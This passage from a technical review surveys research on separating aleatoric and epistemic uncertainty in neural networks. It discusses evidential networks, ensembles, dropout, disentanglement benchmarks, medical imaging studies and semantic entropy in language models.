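| 1/9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 3.2 |

The total is 2 in every row, but the epistemic share goes from 10% to 90%. Accuracy, calibration and log loss are identical, so no test on single outcomes could distinguish the rows. The regulariser's penalty, however, is smaller for rows with smaller ν, so any positive λ pushes the estimate towards entirely epistemic uncertainty. How far it gets depends on λ, the length of training and the constraints of the network. The loss for a single point does not include the amount of data near the input.

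Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin centered their critique on this redundancy in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (2023). After experiments on synthetic and real data, they concluded that the method is a heuristic, not an exact way to quantify uncertainty. Amini and colleagues had already noted that the uncertainty estimates are overconfident when λ = 0 and inflated when λ is large. Their networks remained competitive with ensembles and dropout in accuracy, so it is hard to choose λ by looking at prediction error.

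Classification has a related problem. If Q is the Dirichlet distribution that an evidential classifier outputs for the class probabilities p, a common training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim Q}[-\log p_y] + \lambda\,D(Q\,\|\,\text{uniform}),$$

where the second term measures how far Q is from treating all class probabilities as equally plausible. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that minimising losses of this type does not produce faithful epistemic uncertainty.

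Without the regulariser, the loss is an average over Q, which is lowest when Q puts all its weight on the best value. The optimal Q is therefore a single point, and the network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be zero, however few examples it was trained on. Scoring only the averaged prediction doesn't solve the problem, as the coin agents showed.

With the regulariser, the optimal Q has some spread, but λ determines how much. If η_k is the true probability of class k, the expected objective is lowest for a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1 + η_k/λ. The total evidence, the sum of these parameters, is K + 1/λ for K classes and is therefore the same for every input.

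Suppose there are two classes, the true probability of class A is 0.7, and the network has unlimited data. The true epistemic uncertainty is then zero, but the optimal outputs are as follows.

| λ | Predicted probability of class A | Standard deviation of that probability under Q | Regret (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.248 | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.131 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.045 | 0.00004 |

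All three networks choose class A, so they are equally accurate. The networks with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 also have almost the same log loss, but their reported standard deviations differ by a factor of nearly three. More data would not reduce either standard deviation.

The optimal estimate of epistemic uncertainty can even increase with aleatoric uncertainty. When the total evidence is fixed, the variance of the class probability depends only on the predicted probability and is highest at one half. With λ = 0.1, an input whose true probability is 0.5 gets an epistemic variance of 0.019, while one whose true probability is 0.95 gets 0.008. The noisier input therefore gets the higher epistemic variance, although the network has unlimited data on both.

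In 2023, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman extended the argument beyond particular losses. They concluded that no loss computed from ordinary outcomes seems to reward honest second-order predictions the way a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities. Johnson and colleagues avoid this obstacle by using pairs of labels, which provide information that single labels lack.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) compared evidential estimates with a reference distribution from repeated training, in experiments on classification, regression and count data. The evidential distributions generally did not match the reference, and their spread depended on the regulariser. Jürgens and colleagues concluded that the estimates can at best be interpreted relative to one another, not as absolute values. Jiménez and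 colleagues later made the same kind of comparison for a wider range of methods.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, showed that many evidential objectives fit the network to a fixed target of the kind calculated above, so the learned epistemic uncertainty doesn't vanish even with infinite data. From experiments on real datasets, they concluded that when these methods do well at practical tasks, it is despite poor uncertainty estimates. They suggested adding a genuine source of model uncertainty, which improves the estimates but requires more computation.

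Evidential networks may still be useful for ranking inputs by uncertainty, even if the scale of their estimates is wrong. For example, choosing the 100 most uncertain photographs to send to a specialist requires only the right order. Amini and colleagues trained a network on a cubic curve between −4 and 4, and its epistemic estimate grew outside that range, where it had no data. Shen and colleagues likewise interpret evidential classifiers as detectors of unusual inputs. This is compatible with the loss, which fixes the total evidence only where there are training examples and allows it to fall elsewhere. Some earlier methods encouraged that fall by training on examples from outside the main dataset.

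That defence works best for inputs that are clearly unlike the training data. Among familiar inputs, the optimal evidence is constant, so it is the same for a common skin condition and a rare one that appeared in training. A clinic also can't use a ranking to determine whether noise or ignorance accounts for most of the doubt about one photograph, because that requires both estimates on a common scale.

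## Experiments with known or controlled uncertainty

Researchers need to know the true uncertainty to check whether an estimate has the right size, and not only whether it ranks inputs correctly. In a simulation, they know the function and the noise because they choose both. On real data, they can change one kind of uncertainty, for instance by removing training examples to raise epistemic uncertainty or scrambling labels to raise aleatoric uncertainty, and see which estimate changes. In both types of experiment, some methods have predicted well but separated the two uncertainties badly.

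### Why good coverage can hide bad estimates

Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, criticised the usual test for numerical outcomes, in which researchers train on 90% of a standard dataset and count how many of the remaining outcomes fall inside their prediction intervals. A 95% prediction interval should contain the observed outcome 95% of the time, so its width depends on both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true mean 95% of the time, so its width depends only on epistemic uncertainty. Real datasets contain outcomes but not true means, so the usual test can check only the prediction intervals.

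Errors in the two components can cancel in this test. Suppose the noise variance is 4 and the error in the predicted mean has a variance of 1. A method passes if its estimate of the total variance is 5, however it divides that total between the two components.

| Reported noise variance | Reported epistemic variance | Coverage of 95% prediction intervals | Coverage of 95% confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
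| 4 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 4 | 95% | 99.99% |
| 4.75 | 0.25 | 95% | 67% |

Epistemic uncertainty may also be too small to change coverage noticeably. If the noise variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0.01, the 95% intervals of a method that reports no epistemic uncertainty still cover 94.9% of outcomes.

Even if the true means were available, a single test set could not show whether the confidence intervals are right. Sluijterman and colleagues illustrate this with the model y = ax plus noise, where only the slope a is unknown. Suppose the true slope is 2 and a valid procedure gives a 95% interval of 1.7 to 2.1. The confidence interval at x = 5 is then 8.5 to 10.5, which contains the true value of 10, as do the intervals at every other x for their own true values. With an unlucky training set, the procedure might give 1.5 to 1.9, and the intervals would then miss the true value at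 every x except zero. The measured coverage is therefore 100% or 0%, though the procedure is right for 95% of training sets. The errors of a neural network are less closely linked across inputs, but they still come from one set of weights, so the test points are not independent checks of the intervals.

Log-likelihood, the other common measure, can rise when the predicted mean improves, even if the uncertainty estimate gets worse. Sluijterman and colleagues cite the paper that introduced Monte Carlo dropout, in which the method matched or beat two older methods on log-likelihood across ten datasets. Dropout also had lower prediction error on nine of them, so the improvement may have come from accuracy alone.

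### Simulations of dropout and the bootstrap

Sluijterman and colleagues recommend generating many datasets from the same known function and measuring coverage separately at each input. They tried this with Monte Carlo dropout and with a bootstrap ensemble of 50 small networks. Both methods used the same noise level at every input. For dropout, they tuned the noise level and the dropout rate until the 68% prediction intervals had the right coverage on held-out training data. They note that such tuning can produce almost any desired coverage when there is a single output.

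The first simulation used the curve (2x − 1)³ with constant noise and 1,000 training points. In each of 100 repetitions, the prediction intervals of both methods had almost exactly the right coverage, but the confidence intervals had the wrong coverage. At the 80% level, the confidence intervals contained the true value in every repetition at some inputs and hardly ever at others.

In the second simulation, the noise varied with the input. The bootstrap did better on the usual test of overall coverage, as its 90% prediction intervals contained 86% of outcomes, compared with 83% for dropout. But its coverage was less accurate at individual inputs, too high at some and too low at others. The average squared gap between the coverage at an input and the intended 90% was 0.011 for the bootstrap and 0.005 for dropout, which corresponds to typical gaps of about 10 and 7 percentage points.

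When training data were scarce in the middle of the range, the ranking instead wrongly favored dropout. Dropout's 80% prediction intervals had 83.1% coverage, closer to the target than the bootstrap's 86.8%. However, its confidence intervals were narrowest in that region, where epistemic uncertainty was highest, while the bootstrap's correctly widened there.

For a more realistic test, the researchers built a simulation from the Boston housing data. They fitted a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to the prices and treated its predictions as the true function. They then fitted a second forest to the squared errors of the first and used its predictions as the true noise variance. Finally, they drew new prices and applied both methods at the 80% level.

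| | Bootstrap | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of prediction intervals | 0.796 | 0.979 |
| Average width of confidence intervals | 0.378 | 0.884 |
| Epistemic share of the variance, estimated from the widths | 23% | 82% |
| Squared coverage gap, prediction intervals | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Squared coverage gap, confidence intervals | 0.147 | 0.042 |

The two methods' prediction intervals are about equally good by this score, but one method attributes roughly a quarter of the variance to epistemic uncertainty and the other more than four fifths. Neither split is reliable, because the bootstrap's confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely and dropout's too often. Dropout's score of 0.042 is no better than the 0.04 that intervals would score if they were wide enough to always contain the true value.

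These are small networks, and the assumption of constant noise guaranteed some of the errors in the second simulation. A variance head would remove that assumption but introduce the training problems described in the previous section. The first simulation is harder to dismiss, because the noise was constant, as assumed, and the prediction intervals were accurate at most inputs, yet the confidence intervals still failed.

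### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) compared several methods on an artificial curve and on photographs of faces whose emotions ten people had labelled. The choice of method affected both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, although the researchers had expected it to affect only the epistemic one, since the noise belongs to the data. Flipout, a form of variational inference that learns a mean and a spread for each weight, gave an epistemic estimate of almost zero even for faces that it misclassified. Ensembles were the most accurate on the faces, at 77.8%, and the researchers judged that they also separated the two uncertainties best.

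de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, turned this kind of comparison into a systematic protocol. They require each estimate to follow its own kind of uncertainty, which they call consistency, and not to react to the other kind, which they call orthogonality. Consistency alone is not enough, because a method could satisfy it by reporting the total uncertainty twice.

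Their protocol has two experiments. In the first, they train on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data. The noise in the data does not depend on how many examples the model is trained on, so the aleatoric estimate should stay constant while the epistemic estimate falls as the training set grows. In the second, they shuffle from 0% to 100% of the labels in steps of ten percentage points. The aleatoric estimate should then rise with the share of shuffled labels while the epistemic estimate stays constant.

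Both experiments used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), chemical measurements of wines, and recordings of brain activity from people imagining one of four movements. The methods were deep ensembles of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, Flipout, and DropConnect, which switches off random weights instead of whole units. The two estimates were computed with the entropy formula and with an alternative called Gaussian logits, in which the network predicts a mean and a variance for each class score. Gaussian logits applies the variance formula to those scores before converting them into probabilities.

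The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE) combines the results into one number. If a is the aleatoric estimate, e is the epistemic estimate, and r is the correlation of an estimate with the model's error rate across the steps of an experiment, then

$$\mathrm{UDE} = \tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|r_{\text{noise}}(a)-1| + |r_{\text{size}}(e)-1| + |r_{\text{size}}(a)| + |r_{\text{noise}}(e)|\Big).$$

The first two terms measure consistency, and the last two measure orthogonality. For a deep ensemble on Fashion-MNIST with the entropy formula, the correlations were 0.991, 0.996, −0.763 and 0.561. The UDE is therefore (0.009 + 0.004 + 0.763 + 0.561)/4 = 0.334, and nearly all of it comes from estimates that change with the wrong kind of uncertainty.

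A perfect method would have a UDE of 0. If a method reported the total uncertainty twice, and that total followed the error rate exactly, it would pass both consistency tests and fail both orthogonality tests, for a UDE of 0.5. The averages over the four datasets were as follows.

| Method | UDE, Gaussian logits | UDE, entropy formula |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.729 | 0.460 |
| DropConnect | 0.564 | 0.459 |
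| Flipout | 0.507 | 0.363 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.590 | 0.434 |

By this measure, Gaussian logits did no better than leaving the uncertainty undivided. Their epistemic estimate followed increases in label noise almost as closely as their aleatoric estimate did. The entropy formula did better, but no method kept both of its estimates independent.

The most common failure was that the aleatoric estimate rose with the amount of training data, and so with accuracy. With the entropy formula, this happened in 13 of the 16 combinations of method and dataset. Flipout on CIFAR-10 was one of the exceptions. The rise is probably due to the overconfidence described in the previous section, since a classifier that has memorised a small training set makes low-entropy predictions, which result in a low aleatoric estimate.

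Training time can change whether aleatoric estimates are too low or too high. De Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs (passes through the data) when the dataset was smaller, so with 1% of the data they trained the networks on each example 100 times as often. When they kept the number of epochs fixed on a simple two-class problem, the networks with little data learned boundaries that were too simple, and their aleatoric estimates were too high instead of too low, although the true noise was the same.

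Deep ensembles had the highest accuracy in the data-size experiment, but with the entropy formula they separated the two uncertainties worst of the four methods on CIFAR-10, with a UDE of 0.415 against 0.295 for Monte Carlo dropout. In another test, the researchers varied the dropout rate of a larger network. Accuracy barely changed up to a rate of 0.5, while the UDE was lowest at 0.6. They could therefore improve the separation with almost no loss of accuracy, but they could not have found the better setting from accuracy alone.

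Because the protocol requires many training runs, de Jong and colleagues limited the ImageNet experiment to an ensemble of three networks, four dataset sizes and four noise levels, with a single run of each. The entropy formula achieved a UDE of 0.248. The epistemic estimate had a correlation of only 0.015 with the error rate as label noise increased, whereas the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.947 in absolute value as the dataset size changed. They conclude that on ImageNet the epistemic estimate is consistent and orthogonal but the aleatoric estimate is not orthogonal.

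The good result for the epistemic estimate is based on very few points. Estimates of 1, 2, 2 and 1 at four evenly spaced error rates would also have zero correlation with the error rate, even though they clearly change with the noise. The researchers checked on CIFAR-10 that using four steps instead of ten changed the UDE by at most about 0.05, but that does not rule out such a pattern on ImageNet.

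The result also doesn't carry over to fine-tuned models. An ensemble pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a UDE of 0.545, compared with 0.332 for one trained from scratch. Its epistemic estimates were very small, probably because all three members started from the same weights. Its aleatoric estimate fell as the training set grew, whereas it rose without pretraining. Many practitioners fine-tune existing models, so they can't rely on tests of networks trained from scratch.

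### Removing part of the data

In *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*, Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues removed one kind of example instead of thinning the whole dataset. They predicted weekly deliveries of industrial gas from 29 time series. With all the training data, four methods were almost equally accurate, and their intervals had similar coverage.

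| Method | Prediction error | Coverage (target 95.65%) | Epistemic indicator rose after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.23 | 94.9% | Yes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.22 | 94.9% | Yes |
| Deep ensemble | 0.22 | 95.1% | Yes |
| Evidential network | 0.22 | 94.4% | No |

The researchers then removed 98% of the training data for the series with medium variability. All four methods became less accurate on those series, and their noise estimates did not change significantly. In three of them, the epistemic share of the uncertainty rose. It did not rise in the evidential network, so users would have had no warning that its predictions had worsened. Neither its accuracy nor its coverage on the full data would have revealed this weakness.

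The evidential network also failed in almost all the other versions of the experiment, although Pasini and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause. The random forest failed on the series with high variability, and all four methods responded weakly when the withdrawn series had low variability.

De Jong and colleagues ran a similar test for classifiers, leaving one class at a time out of training. They used the AUC to measure how well each estimate detected the missing class. Here, the AUC is the probability that a random input from the missing class gets a higher estimate than a random input from the other classes. For deep ensembles with the entropy formula, the average AUC was 0.743 for the aleatoric estimate and 0.741 for the epistemic estimate. The aleatoric estimate, which is supposed to measure noise, therefore detected the missing class as well as the epistemic estimate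 did. The researchers left this test out of the UDE.

### Accuracy as a stand-in for uncertainty

The true uncertainties in de Jong and colleagues' datasets are unobservable, so the UDE uses the change in accuracy as a substitute. This assumes that accuracy changes in proportion to the uncertainty the researchers manipulate.

For label noise, the assumption is a reasonable approximation. The true entropy has a correlation of about 0.97 with the error rate over the eleven noise levels, so a perfect aleatoric estimate would lose very little. The relationship is not exactly linear, because each increase in noise raises the entropy less than the one before. In a ten-class problem without noise, replacing a tenth of the labels at random raises the true entropy from 0 to 0.50 nats, while replacing the last tenth raises it only from 2.27 to 2.30. The best possible accuracy falls by nine percentage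 points each time.

Accuracy is a weaker substitute for epistemic uncertainty. It depends only on which class the model ranks first, so more data can bring the model's probabilities much closer to the true ones without changing its accuracy.

The orthogonality test for the epistemic estimate also has a flaw that better measurement would not fix. Noisier labels contain less information, so true epistemic uncertainty usually increases if the number of examples stays the same. For example, the average of 100 measurements has a variance of 0.01 if the noise variance is 1, and 0.04 if it is 4. A method that correctly reported this increase would get a worse UDE. De Jong and colleagues state the orthogonality condition only for cases where the true uncertainties are uncorrelated, but their label-noise experiment assumes that true epistemic uncertainty stays roughly constant. Some of the "leakage"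 in their results may therefore be a correct response to noisier labels.

The finding about aleatoric estimates is more secure. Removing training examples does not change the true noise at any test input, so an estimate that changes with training set size is wrong for at least some sizes, regardless of accuracy.

The UDE also ignores the size of the estimates, because multiplying every estimate by the same number leaves the correlations unchanged. A method whose epistemic estimates are 100 times too small can have a perfect score. This may help explain why Flipout has the lowest average UDE, although Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori advised against using it to separate uncertainties because its epistemic estimates were close to zero. The two groups of experiments also used different Flipout setups, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. The UDE also uses averages over whole datasets,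 so, as de Jong and colleagues acknowledge, a good score does not show that the split is right for an individual input, such as one patient's photograph.

### Larger models with smaller epistemic estimates

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks and networks with Monte Carlo dropout, varying the width of the hidden layers and the number of training examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy tended to rise. One would expect epistemic uncertainty to increase with network size, because a larger network can fit the same training data in more ways.

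On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on little data were expected to have the highest epistemic uncertainty estimates, but their estimates dipped instead, an effect called the epistemic uncertainty hole. ResNet-18, a more modern network, showed a related problem. With fewer than about 1,000 training images, adding images raised the ensemble's epistemic estimate instead of lowering it, and the estimates hardly differed between correct and incorrect predictions.

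They then tested whether the estimates could distinguish CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. Detection worked well for large networks with plenty of data. For large networks with little data, the AUC fell below 0.5, meaning that the house numbers tended to get lower epistemic estimates than the CIFAR-10 pictures. The same happened for small networks with plenty of data, and the hole does not explain that result.

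A smaller epistemic estimate may be appropriate if a wider network really predicts better, because its regret has fallen. But this reasoning can't justify the dip on CIFAR-10, where epistemic estimates were low for networks trained on very little data, or an AUC below 0.5.

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, extended the finding to evidential networks and made the expectations precise. They prove that under exact Bayesian inference, mutual information falls on average as independent data are added. Their second principle, that mutual information should grow as a model gains parameters, has weaker support because they prove it only as an average over all the smaller models contained in the larger one. They concede that one can infer little from this average about any particular pair of models.

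They blame the shrinking estimates on poor approximations of the Bayesian posterior, not on mutual information itself. To correct this, they add a term to an ensemble's training loss that is designed to make epistemic uncertainty highest when there are no data. They report that this restored both expected trends without reducing accuracy or calibration.

### Averaging as an explanation

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes a different explanation that starts from grouping the members of an ensemble. For example, four networks might give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The averaged prediction is 0.7, and the entropy formula gives an epistemic estimate of 0.063 nats. If the first two networks are treated as one model and the last two as another, each pair averages 0.7, so the two models agree and the epistemic estimate is zero. The final prediction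 is still 0.7, so accuracy, calibration and log loss are unchanged.

The groups in this example cancel exactly because of the numbers chosen, but in general the disagreement between groups vanishes as the groups get larger, because their averages approach the same value. The total disagreement among the networks is the disagreement between groups plus the disagreement within them. Grouping leaves out the disagreement within groups, so the formula counts it as aleatoric.

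Kirsch grouped 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. The averaged prediction was the same in every arrangement, but the epistemic estimates fell sharply as the groups grew, and the networks became somewhat worse at detecting photographs of house numbers. The predictions of random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, also differed less from one another as the forests grew.

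He hypothesizes that a wide network does something similar internally. Each layer sums the contributions of many units, which may act like the members of an ensemble, so an ensemble of wide networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles. He draws a speculative connection to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which networks trained from different random starts reach the same function under suitable conditions and therefore make the same predictions.

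To test the hypothesis, Kirsch tried to recover an ensemble from a single wide network. He trained ten masks, each keeping a different subset of the weights, to classify the training digits correctly while differing as much as possible from one another. The resulting sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. This is compatible with the hypothesis but does not confirm it, because the training objective rewarded differences between the masks and may have created the disagreement instead of uncovering it. For large image classifiers, he split each network's output by region of the image. The resulting epistemic estimates identified errors better in some models but had worse calibration.

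The two explanations are compatible, since an ensemble whose members all average away their differences approximates the posterior poorly. Deep ensembles may be especially prone to this problem because Jiménez and colleagues found that disagreement among their members does not capture data uncertainty. If wider networks depend less on their random initialization, that disagreement shrinks even when training on a fresh sample of data would change the prediction considerably.

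Kirsch also reproduced the MNIST result of Fellaji and Pennerath, using networks up to 128 times as wide as the smallest. Accuracy stayed about the same as width increased, while the epistemic estimates fell. Some of his results for using the epistemic estimate to detect pictures of clothing are below.

| Relative width | AUC | Average gap between unfamiliar and familiar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.824 | 0.188 |
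| 8 | 0.842 | 0.144 |
| 32 | 0.847 | 0.099 |
| 128 | 0.848 | 0.100 |

The gap nearly halved, but the AUC rose slightly, so the wider networks ranked the pictures a little better. The shrinkage therefore matters mainly to someone who needs the size of the estimate, for example to set a fixed threshold for consulting a specialist or to compare the estimate with the noise. It might not affect someone who only wants to review the most uncertain cases first.

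An independent study has confirmed that estimates of epistemic uncertainty shrink as simple networks get larger, and Fellaji and colleagues found the same trend in evidential networks. The evidence for larger architectures is less direct. Kirsch measured the effect of width only in simple networks on MNIST. His experiments with large image classifiers tested whether he could extract more disagreement from them, but not whether their size had reduced it. His explanation is still a hypothesis, and he notes that larger models generally have better uncertainty estimates in other respects, such as calibration.

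### From artificial noise to real tasks

Practitioners can learn more from a method's failure in a simulation than from its success. If its confidence intervals are wrong for a smooth curve with constant noise, good predictions on a harder problem are not enough reason to trust its intervals there. A success may depend on conditions that real tasks don't share, such as bell-shaped noise or a function that the network learns easily.

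Building the simulation from real data makes the inputs realistic but not necessarily the outcomes. In the Boston housing example, the forests used shallow trees, which smooth over some of the real variation in prices. The second forest was trained on the first one's errors, so the variation the first forest missed became part of the simulated noise. The simulated problem is therefore probably smoother and noisier than the original, which leaves less variation in the mean for a network to get wrong.

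Shuffled labels also differ from most real ambiguity because random shuffling affects every picture equally and makes every wrong class equally likely. In a clinic, some photographs are clearer than others, and a blurry one usually leaves only two or three plausible conditions. A network could learn that a fixed share of its training labels are wrong without learning to recognise which photographs are ambiguous.

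De Jong and colleagues rejected blurring the pictures, though it would look more natural, because it would not change one kind of uncertainty at a time. A blurred picture may still contain the information needed for the right answer, but in a form that is harder to learn. In that case, blurring increases epistemic uncertainty, either along with aleatoric uncertainty or instead of it.

On real tasks, the two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. A rare skin condition may have few training examples, which creates epistemic uncertainty, and also look like several other conditions, which creates aleatoric uncertainty. Experiments that change one kind while trying to hold the other fixed don't test this case. Testing it requires real inputs whose ambiguity has been measured, usually by collecting several independent labels for each.

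## Evidence from medical imaging and language models

In medical image segmentation, a model assigns a class, such as tumour or background, to every pixel. Several specialists often outline the same lesion to create the test data, which gives researchers the repeated labels that most real tasks lack. Where the outlines differ, the image is ambiguous, and researchers can measure that ambiguity and compare it with the model's aleatoric estimate. Language models are harder to test because people can disagree about what a question means as well as about its answer.

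### Segmentation with several annotators

Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, trained models on three datasets with several outlines per image. The first has 15,096 lung CT slices, each outlined by four radiologists. The second has 2,260 MRI slices of tumours behind the nose, each with four outlines. The third has 1,345 retinal photographs, each outlined by five ophthalmologists.

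The study combined four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with five ways of modelling epistemic uncertainty. The simplest aleatoric model is an ordinary network with a softmax output that gives each pixel a set of class probabilities. The other three generate several plausible segmentations of the same image. The Stochastic Segmentation Network (SSN) predicts a joint normal distribution over the scores of all pixels. The Probabilistic U-Net varies a few hidden variables, and the diffusion model turns random noise into a segmentation step by step.

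The epistemic options were an ensemble of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout, two versions of SWAG (which fits a bell curve to snapshots of the weights from late in training), and no epistemic method. An ordinary softmax network with no epistemic method gives only one prediction, so 19 of the 20 combinations were usable. The researchers applied the entropy formula to each pixel.

They tested each combination on three tasks. In theory, the epistemic estimate should be best at detecting unfamiliar images, the aleatoric estimate should be best at predicting where annotators disagree, and total uncertainty should be best calibrated. If U_c is the score of the estimate that theory favours and U_i is the score of the alternative, their measure of separation is

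$$\Delta = \frac{4}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{U_c}{U_i}\right) - 1,$$

with the sign reversed for scores where lower is better. It is 0 when the two estimates do equally well. If the epistemic estimate detects unfamiliar images with an AUC of 0.8 and the aleatoric estimate with an AUC of 0.7, Δ is 0.085.

The theoretically preferred estimate did better for most models and tasks. The table shows each combination's average rank among the 19 (lower is better), first for its scores on the three tasks and then for Δ.

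| Combination | Task rank: lung, MRI, retina | Separation rank: lung, MRI, retina |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ensemble | 4.8, 1.6, 2.5 | 6.4, 4.8, 5.0 |
| SSN, ensemble | 7.9, 2.8, 5.5 | 10.3, 5.1, 5.6 |
| Probabilistic U-Net, ensemble | 8.4, 12.6, 6.9 | 9.1, 6.7, 6.2 |
| Diffusion, ensemble | 3.7, 7.8, 9.8 | 6.5, 7.7, 7.5 |
| Softmax, dropout | 10.5, 4.3, 5.4 | 9.9, 8.4, 10.2 |

The softmax ensemble, the simplest of the ensembles, did best overall on both rankings. Christensen and colleagues suggest that ensembles do well because each member trains independently, whereas dropout and SWAG get all their variation from a single training run.

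In the study, good scores on the uncertainty tasks didn't guarantee good separation. On the retina photographs, softmax with dropout had a slightly better task rank than the Probabilistic U-Net ensemble (5.4 against 6.9) but a much worse separation rank (10.2 against 6.2). The softmax ensemble scored best on calibration, but the researchers recommend a diffusion model with SWAG to users who care most about separation. The study doesn't score the segmentations themselves, for example by their overlap with the specialists' outlines, so it can't show whether better segmentation goes with better separation.

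We also can't infer much about the size of the estimates from a good Δ. For every model with an epistemic method, the average epistemic estimate was less than 0.2 times the aleatoric estimate, even on unfamiliar images, so it made up less than a sixth of the total. Some of the unfamiliar images were blurred or noisy, so their true aleatoric uncertainty may have been high. But the unfamiliar retina photographs came from two other cameras, and a user who took their epistemic shares literally would conclude that training on images from those cameras would hardly help. The researchers tried multiplying the epistemic estimates by a constant before adding them to the aleatoric ones, but this did not work.

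The method used to combine a model's pixel uncertainty estimates into one number per image also matters. A plain average gives large lung nodules higher uncertainty than small ones, so a detector may flag them as unfamiliar just because they are large. Dividing by the length of the nodule's border reduced this problem and gave the best detection of unfamiliar lung scans.

All these networks had 16 to 17 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 128-by-128-pixel images. Christensen and colleagues did not vary network size, but they expect larger networks to have even smaller epistemic estimates, as Fellaji and Pennerath found for classifiers. The lung data are also a limited test of ambiguity, because the radiologists mostly disagreed about whether a nodule was present rather than where its edge was.

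### Chest X-rays

*Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baur, Samek and Ma, 2025) compared 13 methods on MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection of chest X-rays with labels for 14 findings. The study used two small networks pretrained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 and a ViT-Tiny (a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches). It left out larger models because they improved validation results only slightly.

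The methods performed similarly on most tasks. When models abstained on their most uncertain cases, accuracy averaged over all abstention rates was between 0.82 and 0.84 for most methods. Expected calibration error was below 0.04 for almost all methods. But the AUC for detecting corrupted images ranged from 0.55 to 0.99.

To test how well the methods separated the two kinds of uncertainty, the researchers checked whether the epistemic estimate detected corrupted images better than the aleatoric estimate did. With the transformer, it did so only for deep ensembles, shallow ensembles (one network with several output heads) and a method that masks parts of the attention mechanism. With the ResNet, it clearly did so for both kinds of ensemble, evidential networks and a classifier that models label noise. For almost all methods, the two estimates were also significantly correlated.

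Calibration did not predict which methods passed the separation test. SWAG was the best-calibrated method overall but failed with both networks. Evidential networks were by far the worst calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 0.4, but passed with the ResNet. Choosing a method by calibration, a measure of prediction quality, would therefore have meant choosing one that failed the test on real medical data.

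However, a weakness of the separation test is that corruptions such as blur, noise and masks that hid part of the image may also have raised true aleatoric uncertainty. Higher aleatoric estimates for these images may therefore have been correct.

MIMIC-CXR-JPG also labels some findings as uncertain, and Baur and colleagues used these labels to test aleatoric estimates directly. Almost every method's best estimate, whether aleatoric, epistemic or total, detected the uncertain findings with an AUC between 0.58 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance, so none of the three types was much use for identifying them.

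Labelling errors further complicate the aleatoric estimate. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes another widely used collection, which has 112,120 chest X-rays labelled by software that reads radiology reports with about 90% accuracy. If 10% of the labels for some finding were wrong at random, a model that predicted the label probabilities perfectly would have an aleatoric estimate of 0.325 nats even for a completely clear X-ray. Taking the X-ray again would not reduce this estimate, because the noise is in the labels.

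Epistemic estimates can still be useful in this setting. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) applied Monte Carlo dropout to a classifier for eight chest findings, trained on 137,593 images. The epistemic estimate tracked how well the model generalised as the training set grew, and it flagged predictions that were confident but prone to error. These results support using the estimate as a warning, but it could serve that purpose even if its size were wrong or it also responded to noise.

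### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so researchers usually measure its uncertainty over meanings instead of words. They sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and compute the entropy over the groups. This measure, called semantic entropy, treats question answering as classification, with each meaning as a class.

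The answers may still fall into several groups for different reasons. "Who won the race?" has different answers because it doesn't specify the race. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several reasonable answers even when its meaning is clear. A model may give five different birthplaces for an actor because it did not learn the right one in training. The first case calls for a follow-up question, the second for a list of options, and the third for a search or a better model.

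These causes don't all affect uncertainty estimates in the same direction. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested Gemma-3-12b-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. When questions had several correct answers, the model's correct responses had higher uncertainty scores, which overlapped more with the scores of its incorrect responses. Underspecified questions had lower scores than questions the model answered incorrectly. The model often stuck to one interpretation, so its answers were consistent even though the question was unclear. For some models, asking directly for a confidence level was a better way to detect underspecified questions.

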